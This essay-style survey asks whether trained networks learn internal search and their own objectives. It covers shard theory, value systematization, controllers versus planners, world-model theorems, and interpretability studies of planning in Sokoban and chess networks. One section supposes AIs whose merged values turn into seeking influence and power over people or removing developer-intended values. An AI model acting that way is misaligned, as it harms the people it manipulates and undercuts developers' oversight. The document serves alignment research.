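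The experiments also don't show whether the mouse searches. It can do more than the step rule from the grid example, which would get stuck against the first wall. But these mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. A program can find that route without comparing alternatives, by blocking off dead ends one square at a time until only the route is left. Each step uses only neighbouring squares, which suits the kind of image-processing network that controls the mouse, though with 15 layers it could do only a limited amount of this. Mini and colleagues didn't test whether the mouse uses this method, compares routes, or relies on some rougher set of habits.

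They did show that researchers can partly redirect a trained network without first finding a search inside it. Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search, had assumed that researchers would need to find that search. In this small network, finding where the target's location was stored was enough to redirect it partly, though it was still somewhat drawn to the corner.

### Would the shards merge?

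Wentworth doubted that training would produce shards, because a collection of separate computations for different situations is much less compact than a search with a simple objective. But one compact procedure could generate a different objective for each situation, just as one search generates a different plan for each problem.

A more serious objection is that shards won't last, even if training produces them. An agent whose values take turns in control can work against itself. Suppose its candy shard is active in the evening and its savings shard in the morning. Every evening it buys a box of candy for $10, and every morning it sells the box for $8. It loses $2 a day and never eats any candy. Both values would do better under a fixed rule, such as buying one box a week and eating it. An agent that can predict its own behaviour might notice this and adopt the rule.

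There is a mathematical reason to think that such bargains end in something like a single objective. Let $u_1$ be how well a plan does by one value and $u_2$ how well it does by the other. If the agent has found a plan that it can't improve for both values at once, and it is allowed to choose between plans at random, then its plan maximizes

$$w u_1 + (1-w) u_2$$

for some weight w between 0 and 1. An observer could then describe the agent as pursuing one objective.

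People who argue about this often use the term "wrapper-mind" for a mind that has a fixed goal and uses all its other abilities to serve that goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) argued that wrapper-minds would be far worse to create than other minds, and that human values differ from a wrapper-mind's goal because people can revise them. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov gave the standard argument that advanced AIs will end up as wrapper-minds, because consistent decisions seem to imply a fixed goal and training seems to favour one. Nesov didn't fully endorse these reasons, but added that an AI that isn't a wrapper-mind might still build one, because a wrapper-mind would be the most efficient way to manage the universe.

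Turner asked what pressure would turn a network into a wrapper-mind, and why anyone should expect a single goal that is active in every context when nobody had observed one in a trained network. He also rejected the bargaining argument's assumption that each value gives every plan a score. On his account, a candy shard is a set of influences on decisions and might not even rank its own outputs, so there may be nothing to substitute for $u_1$ in the formula.

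That reply is convincing for the rule about salivating, but less so for more sophisticated shards. The diamond shard in Turner's code scores plans. According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, large networks could contain shards intelligent enough to negotiate with each other, and it's hard to see how a shard could negotiate without being able to tell which outcomes are better for it.

Turner relied on reflection to protect value-child from misleading thoughts, but reflection also lets an agent remove some of its values. In one of his examples, a kind man becomes abusive whenever he is in a particular vacation home. If the man knows this, he will avoid the house and try to remove the part of himself that it triggers. This is a good outcome, but an AI could use the same process to remove a value its developers wanted to keep.

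Others accept that shards will bargain but deny that the result would be like a paperclip maximizer. Pope expected a person's settled values to look like a negotiated agreement among all the things they care about. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post, interstice, compared this to physics, where one can calculate an object's path step by step from Newton's laws or all at once by minimizing a single quantity. Similarly, a civilization that reaches agreements might act as though it had one objective without anyone writing it down. Interstice thought this would also be safer, since a small mistake in a written objective could destroy everything of value, while a bargaining process might still work despite a small mistake in its starting point.

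This reply seems right about mechanism, because the formula describes which plan the agent ends up with but not how the agent arrives at it. A merged agent has a coherent behavioural objective but might have no mesa-objective.

### When one value replaces several

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a way of merging values that is less like a compromise. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. In Ngo's clearest example, utilitarianism, someone starts with many ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers most of them. If that person used to value honesty for its own sake, they might now lie whenever lying is useful.

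An AI could change in the same way. It might begin with values its users mostly approve of, plus some that training rewarded by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. If it also values emotional connections with people, those two values might combine into a goal of gaining influence over people. An AI that values curiosity and stockpiling resources might come to seek power over the world. Ngo therefore thought shards were worth studying but was sceptical of using them to argue that AI is unlikely to be dangerous. Some shards could form a coalition that left others with almost no power.

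A commenter asked why any agent would replace its values with a simpler principle. If an agent values three things, finding a principle that generates all three gives it no reason to stop caring about them. It might use the principle as a shortcut, the way someone who loves two particular people might promote economic growth for their sake, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served the original values. On this view, people who gradually come to care about the principle itself have lost track of why they adopted it.

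Ngo replied that the original values often aren't clear enough to check against. A person with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for deciding between them, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. A broader value settles such cases, but it changes what the rules mean. Another commenter thought the person could just record an exception for each conflict as it came up. Chess experts seem to learn this way, with their rules gaining detail and exceptions over time. An agent that did the same would become more consistent without its values becoming simpler.

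If Ngo is right, AIs' values should become fewer and broader as the AIs become more capable. If conflicts between values mostly lead to exceptions, the values should stay numerous and depend on context in increasingly fine detail. Ngo called his account speculative and expected AIs to systematize their values less than people do, partly because AIs have more room to store complicated values.

It may also be hard to tell where one value stops and the next begins. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value isn't located in one piece of the brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who runs into an old friend may feel a moment of warmth without resuming the habits that made up the friendship. If values are spread out like this, they aren't much like separate parties that could bargain with each other. tsvibt allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values in one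 place.

The small agents that researchers have studied so far don't settle the question. The mouse's priorities change with how close the cheese looks, while Brown and Young's maze agents mostly kept to one ranking of objects. But Brown and Young varied the available objects much more than the surrounding situation. Nobody has shown that either kind of agent can think about its own values, the ability that Ngo and Turner both expect to matter most.

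## Does coping with new situations require search?

Hubinger's main reply to the lunar lander example was that only search produces capabilities robust enough to be dangerous. Mikulik suggested more tentatively that selectors keep pursuing their objectives on strange inputs, while controllers tend to break down. If they are right, Hubinger and colleagues lost little by leaving controllers out of their definition, because a controller would lose its competence soon after leaving familiar conditions.

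Whether controllers break down in a new situation depends on what is new about it. A very simple controller can handle some kinds of novelty perfectly and fail completely at others.

### A push and a pit

Suppose that something moves along a line and should stay at 0. Its position at time t is x(t), and at each step a controller chooses a move, u(t):

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$$

The penalty for each step is x² + u², where x is the position and u is the move, so it grows with the distance from 0 and the size of the move. The controller should keep the total penalty over all future steps as low as possible. Jumping straight from 10 to 0 adds 100 for the position and 100 for the move, or 200 in total.

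Algebra gives a better rule. Assume that the lowest possible total cost from position x is px², for some number p. The best move is then the one that minimises u² + p(x + u)², which is u = −px/(1 + p). Putting this back into the total cost gives p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618 and the rule is

$$u = -0.618x$$

This rule takes the system from 10 to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, at a total cost of 161.8. If someone then pushes the system out to 20, the rule brings it back to 7.64, then 2.92, then 1.11. It would also bring the system from a million to within a hundredth of 0 in twenty steps, even if nobody had tested it beyond 10. Each step takes a single multiplication, and the controller never compares one move with another.

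Suppose the line has a pit between 3 and 5, and nothing that lands in it gets out. From 10, the rule moves first to 3.82, which is in the pit. A slightly longer move, to 2.9, would have cleared the pit and raised the total cost by just over 1%. But the rule doesn't take pits into account, so it makes the same move as before. From 20, it clears the pit because its first two moves happen to land at 7.64 and 2.92. A tester who tried only that starting point would wrongly conclude that the rule avoids pits.

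The old rule is still the best one after the push, because the push changes only where the system is. The pit changes the problem the system faces, so a different rule becomes best. Mikulik's worry about controllers is therefore wrong for this controller when it faces disturbances of any size, but right when it faces the pit.

Even a changed problem doesn't always call for search. If moving becomes twice as expensive, so that each step costs x² + 2u², the same algebra gives u = −0.5x. For a movement cost of ru², the general solution is

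$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4r}}{2}, \qquad u = -\frac{p}{r + p}\,x$$

A controller that stored this formula instead of the number 0.618 could adjust as soon as it received a new value of r, still without comparing any moves.

### How far can formulas go?

The guided missile in *Selection vs Control*, which Demski later called his rocket example, is a more capable controller of this type. It has a world model and a goal but does no search. In a later exchange with Mikulik, Demski suggested that such controllers could be quite simple, so training might find them. Penalizing processing time to prevent mesa-optimizers might also fail to prevent these controllers, since they use no processing time for search.

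A controller like the rocket could avoid the pit if its model included pits. It could predict where its usual move would land and, if that was in a pit, aim just past the far edge. This takes prediction but hardly any comparison. With many pits and a limit on the length of each move, a formula would be much harder to write, because clearing one pit might leave the controller with no safe next move. The obvious approach would be to try out sequences of moves in the model.

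Mikulik doubted that formulas would be enough for complex tasks. Suppose a rocket has to pick a good target in an area and choose a trajectory that evades countermeasures. Mikulik "would be somewhat surprised" if the best policy for that didn't involve search. But OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, did well in fairly complex games without any search built in. Both have a memory they could in principle use to search internally. Mikulik doubted that they did, but couldn't rule it out.

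Demski thought Mikulik could be right about complex tasks but called it "extremely unclear". He wasn't sure, for example, whether the fast Fourier transform, a fairly complex algorithm for breaking a signal into frequencies, counts as search. He asked how sophisticated a system can get without search, and how to define both "search" and "sophisticated" so that the answer is "not very". Neither he nor Mikulik had such definitions. Without them, Mikulik's intuition about rockets that dodge countermeasures is still plausible, but it doesn't establish a general rule about complex tasks.

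Another commenter on Demski's post thought that people use search only when they can't do control theory. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, one could try many patterns of switching the heater on and off, but none would beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Demski's counterexample was chess, where search is extremely useful even though the rules are perfectly known and there is no randomness or hidden information. So a complete understanding of how a system works doesn't always provide a formula for what to do in it.

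### Maps and feedback

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth explained why a model is helpful when the problem changes. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They could put the rocks on a balance one at a time and keep the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet takes more work, but they can make it before they know the task and reuse it for others, such as picking out rocks that together weigh a certain amount.

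But a spreadsheet can contain mistakes, for example because the scale drifted or someone mixed up two rocks. Wentworth pointed out that many feedback controllers work well even when the model behind them isn't quite right. In the line example, suppose that each move carries the system only 80% as far as it should. The rule u = −0.618x still works, though more slowly, taking the system from 10 to 5.06, then 2.56, then 1.29. If a planner instead worked out all the moves in advance and made them without checking the system's position, the system would end up at 2, because the planned moves add up to 10 but would carry it only 8.

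Real planners usually avoid this by checking where they are and planning again, as a chess program does after every move, so their robustness comes partly from feedback. Search inside an inaccurate model can fail where a simple controller would have coped.

### Learning after training ends

A network can also deal with a changed problem by learning about it while acting. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained networks on tasks resembling a row of slot machines, with different payouts in each episode. Even after the researchers froze the parameters, the networks improved during an episode, first trying the machines and then settling on one that paid well. Since the parameters couldn't change, the networks must have kept what they learned in their activations.

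Demski called such networks mesa-learners. Controllers had seemed less worrying than systems that search, because they don't plan strategically using a world model. Demski thought mesa-learners were a significant counterargument, since a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and come up with clever behaviour. Hubinger said training could produce mesa-learners because it updates a network only after the network has acted, so if a task requires learning partway through an episode, the network has to do that learning itself.

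Shah objected that this was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that can't see which machine is best has to choose based on what each has paid so far, so any good policy for this task will depend on past observations, just as a good Pong policy depends on where the ball is. Shah didn't mind people calling the slot machine policy a learning algorithm, but thought the policy was roughly zero evidence that the network contained a search.

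A very simple program illustrates Shah's point. Suppose one machine pays out a dollar 80% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. The program picks its first machine at random, then repeats its last choice if that choice paid and switches if it didn't. It picks the better machine 50% of the time on its first pull and 80% of the time on every later pull, so its average winnings rise from 50 cents to 68 cents per pull. Its code never changes, and it remembers only its last pull. Anyone looking only at its winnings would see it improve with experience.

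Demski replied that he had been trying to make much the same point with an example about weather. If wet spells vary in length and a rainy day makes rain more likely the next day, a good forecaster will predict more rain after a single wet day, which looks a little like learning from one example. If the chance of rain also rises with each additional wet day, and the patterns drift over time, the forecaster has more to adapt to. With enough variety, a good forecaster starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski saw no reason for AI systems to stop partway along this spectrum, which made him think inner alignment problems were more likely. Shah said it was unclear how else one could think about it.

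Mesa-learners therefore weaken the claim that only search can handle a changed problem. But they need feedback, so they have to survive their mistakes. An agent can find the best slot machine by losing a few coins, but it can't learn to avoid a pit by falling into it. The case for search is much stronger when no ready-made formula fits the new problem and the agent can't safely experiment. To do well then, it has to know something about the consequences of its actions before it acts.

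### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of long tasks without learning how its environment works. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and that it's possible to get from any state to any other.

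The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, then picks one action. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

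In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof shows how to recover these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or step right first and then have the door open more than k times. A competent agent will step right if k is 50 and left if k is 90. The observer can estimate the 70% from the agent's first steps alone, by trying different values of k and noting where the agent switches from right to left.

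Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate, $\hat{P}$, is limited by

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Long-term competence requires accurate information, even if the agent fails often. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.0105 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the ideal one must still be accurate to within about 0.03 at the greater depth.

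The bound is much weaker, in relative terms, for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51 could be off by 0.0067, more than six times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still know almost nothing about unlikely disasters.

Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues considered agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. They proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy doesn't reveal useful limits on how likely each action is to produce each outcome. To choose between two levers, for example, it only needs to know which is more likely to open the door. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%.

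Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the full state, though random choices make the recovered model less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version in which the agent only has to do well on average. Nayebi also found that when part of the state is hidden, the agent also needs a memory that distinguishes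 histories with different likely futures.

An agent's knowledge doesn't have to cover its whole environment. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), agents in complex environments often succeed despite having a completely wrong model of the parts that don't matter to their tasks. A delivery robot could do its job very well without knowing anything about a staircase it never uses.

### Why a world model doesn't imply search

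Richens and colleagues explicitly say that their theorem doesn't prove that an agent with a world model must use it to plan. Their procedure for recovering the world model uses only the agent's actions, so it would recover the same model from a planner and an enormous lookup table if the two always chose the same actions.

The controller on the line shows how a policy can contain information about the world without using a model. If each move shifted the system only half as far, the best rule would be u = −0.78x instead of u = −0.618x, so someone who knows the costs and sees the number 0.618 can work out how far each move shifts the system. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes the general point that any policy is optimal in only a small subset of possible environments, so learning that a policy is optimal reveals something about its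 environment. Whoever derived the controller's rule had to use information about how far each move shifts the system, but the controller only multiplies x by a fixed number.

Richens and colleagues argue that the Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, despite its reputation for doing so. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state with the same action, and it counts this set of responses as a model. By that standard, a controller that took the same action in every state could also have a model.

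The 2025 theorem does make a lookup table less plausible as an alternative to search. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that could handle all of them couldn't store a separate answer for each. It would have to work out its actions from the goal and what it knows. That comes close to what Wentworth calls general-purpose search, but the agent might still use formulas instead of comparing candidates. The theorem also applies to agents that can handle only a small, carefully chosen set of goals, and for those a table might be enough.

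### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a similar problem telling whether a rat presses a lever to get food or just out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes how researchers test this with a method called outcome devaluation.

Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in a separate phase, researchers give some of them pellets followed by an injection that makes them ill, so that they come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on different days. All the rats can then press the lever again, but no pellets arrive. If the rats that dislike the pellets now press less than the controls, they must have been pressing because they expected pellets and wanted them. If they press just as much, even though they would refuse a pellet, they were pressing out of habit.

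The researchers withhold the pellets so that the rat can't learn from new experience. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat with a habit could discover that pressing now leads to something unpleasant and gradually stop, much as a mesa-learner gives up on a bad slot machine. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes an experiment in which researchers let rats eat their fill of one type of pellet, then recorded their lever pressing for five minutes without pellets and another 25 minutes with them.

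The same animal can change from one form of control to the other. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for. Longer training often produces habits, but how reliably the reward comes also matters. Bouton and colleagues taught rats to press during a 30-second tone. When pressing earned a reward in only about half of the tones, the rats still passed the devaluation test after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewards, although other procedures had produced habits after about 360 rewards. When every tone led to a reward, the rats formed habits. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make the behaviour goal-directed again, so the habit seems to suppress the earlier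 knowledge without erasing it.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of this test for AI. Researchers would train an agent through rewards and then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. They would then check whether the agent kept working for that outcome.

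An agent that stopped immediately would have shown that its behaviour depends on what it expects its actions to produce and on that outcome's current value, but not that it compares options. A program could store two facts, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are good, and press the lever whenever both are true. It would stop as soon as the second fact changed.

An agent that kept pressing the lever wouldn't necessarily be acting out of habit either. If it had learned to value pressing the lever for its own sake, it could search carefully for ways to reach the lever, and making the pellets worthless wouldn't affect its plans. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about how an agent solves them.

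## Have game-playing networks learned to search?

Some researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks for the parts of a search. Games are a good place to start because it's clear what a plan in a game would be. Programmers have also been writing search programs for chess for decades, so researchers know roughly what to look for.

### A puzzle and a network with no built-in planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves around a grid, pushing every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of eight by eight squares.

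In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. Its memory is made of channels that line up with the puzzle's grid, much like those in the maze-solving mouse's network. Three layers update this memory, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. The updates mostly use small tables of weights called kernels, which combine the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares. The network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board.

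The network learned from reward alone, without being given a model of the game's rules or a planning procedure. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. It still rivalled systems with built-in planning, and its success rate rose by 4.7% when it got six extra steps of computation before its first move. Extra time would help a search, but it might also help a set of heuristics that takes a while to settle.

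### Reading the plan and rewriting it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that such a network plans: it must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, if at all. The other predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square and had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only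 the puzzle. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with a few mistakes.

To test whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the shorter option. The researchers then used the vectors that the probes had learned to edit the agent's memory. They marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and marked the start of the long route with the direction that leads along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. As a baseline, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

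| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from watching plans develop in levels designed for the purpose. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Before the agent pushed the box, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. But a learned rule about blocked corridors could also have caused this change. Bush and colleagues also saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once.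 They concluded that the process strongly resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied another DRC network and distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They used "search" in the narrow sense, but allowed the competing plans to be partial. They readily found a plan in the network, and on hard levels their probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones where A* has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't explicitly search.

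They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. When the researchers gave the network six extra steps of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have learned during training to stall while its plan is still poor.

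### How the paths grow

A later paper by much of the same team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), works out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The team could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

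The memory has 96 channels, and the researchers classified 59 of them as path channels. To check this, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from what it had just seen. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. The other 37 channels' memory clearly matters too, since erasing it cut the solve rate by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory of a random 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the 37 other channels.

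Suppose a box is in column 1, its target is in column 5, and the floor between them is clear. The box needs four pushes to the right, from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first raises the activity in its push-right channels near the box and near the target, say at columns 1 and 4. Extension kernels then spread this activity one square at a time, forwards from column 1 to column 2 and backwards from column 4 to column 3, which completes the path. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the extension kernels, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

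When a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative numbers there. The kernels that extend paths also spread these negative numbers back along the path, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow. To test this, the researchers looked for moments when part of a plan suddenly faded next to a negative square, and made that square's number positive. In the channels for distant pushes, this stopped the fading 85.1% of the time. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. The same change worked only 48.9% of the time in the channels for imminent pushes, where negative numbers also have other functions.

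One of those functions is choosing between paths. If channels for two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Normally one route soon became inactive, but when the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active.

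The 2024 paper had failed to find this comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a value attached to each plan, whereas the network compares the strength of pieces of paths, one square at a time. Researchers can easily miss a search if its parts don't take the form they expect.

Understanding the procedure also helped the researchers improve it. The original network could solve simple zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger ones its paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. A larger factor could help on bigger levels, but it sometimes left the network stuck on a bad path while the rest of its plan changed chaotically.

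### Does the Sokoban network have its own objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 paper "answers, in the affirmative" the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They argue that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like estimates of value. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, both spread along the paths, and the network selects the strongest path.

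This learned value also differs from the training reward, because the reward penalizes every step but the path channels don't account for path length. The network usually finds the shorter of two paths only because the two ends of the shorter path meet sooner. The researchers tested this by giving the network a memory containing two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, even though the six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6 points. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

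Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the same numbers serve as the plan and as its score, and the researchers found no separate part that rates a finished plan. The network might still qualify under Hubinger's looser reading. The mismatch between the network's choices and the training reward is also weak evidence that it has a different goal. Its search could be imperfect, since a program meant to find short routes would make the same choices if it accepted the first route it completed and broke ties badly.

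The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers did find the same main structures in four other networks of this type, which they had trained separately. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but said it was still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

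### Grandmaster chess without a search program

In chess, the best-known evidence first seemed to favour heuristics. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, searches through a huge number of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's skill a network could learn without a search program to help it. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending up to 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

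A short program plays chess by running the network once for each legal move and picking the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for the chess system AlphaZero using tree search and 99.8% for the chess program Stockfish. The network couldn't have memorized most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

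Training may have done the network's selecting in advance, as with the arrow table in the earlier grid example. The network learned from moves that Stockfish had labelled, which took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of searching. But "searchless" describes only what happens outside the network. The system as a whole compares candidates one move deep, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't look for a search inside the network. They found that, among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 or 16 layers worked much better than those with 2 or 4, while 32 layers were no better than 16. More layers could allow more steps of look-ahead, or just better pattern recognition.

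The system sometimes drew or even lost positions it had almost won. It gave the same top score to a move that forced checkmate in three and one that forced it in five, and it didn't remember which line it had been following, so it could drift between them without finishing. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the network's five best moves all looked almost certain to win. Comparing moves well at each turn was enough for grandmaster-level play, but without a lasting plan the system couldn't always finish a game.

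### Look-ahead inside Leela

The first strong evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network came a few months later, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a network with a tree search. They removed the tree search and examined the part of the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Unlike the Sokoban network, this transformer was trained to imitate the results of tree searches.

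Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They followed the best line for three moves, which were Leela's first move, the opponent's reply, and Leela's next move. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could ask whether the third move's destination square was already important when Leela was choosing the first move.

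They tested this by slightly changing each position, such as by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into Leela's processing of the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's square typically reduced the correct first move's chances by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Copying those for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

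The researchers also found that one of Leela's many attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A single number in this head controls the flow between those two squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the correct move's chances by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe also identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

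Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the third move. Their attention follows how knights, bishops or rooks move. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's square, Leela became much less likely to find the right first move in 60% of the puzzles they tested. So Leela seems to predict some consequences of a future move before choosing the current one.

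Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they hadn't tested whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela was about equally likely to play. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the two lines compete and their later moves affect Leela's choice.

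Cruz also found faint traces of Leela's moves further ahead, up to the seventh in the sequence. The look-ahead varied with the position. One head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, another when it didn't, and the effects depended on whether the opponent captured on the square where Leela had just moved. Cruz said the experiments couldn't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

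### When look-ahead finds the move and Leela plays another

Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and some needed only a checkmate in two moves.

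The look-ahead was still working in these positions. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes could often read the third move. The right answer usually involved a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced it with a quiet move. The last layers generally put more weight on protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to give threats less weight, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

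This supports their view that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead, but the adjustment must also have other effects. In a general set of puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that the network used to get right. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making a player bolder will help it solve many of them whether or not it had already found the answer.

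Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of the weight to the right move, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting. Caution presumably works well in ordinary games, which make up most of the training data.

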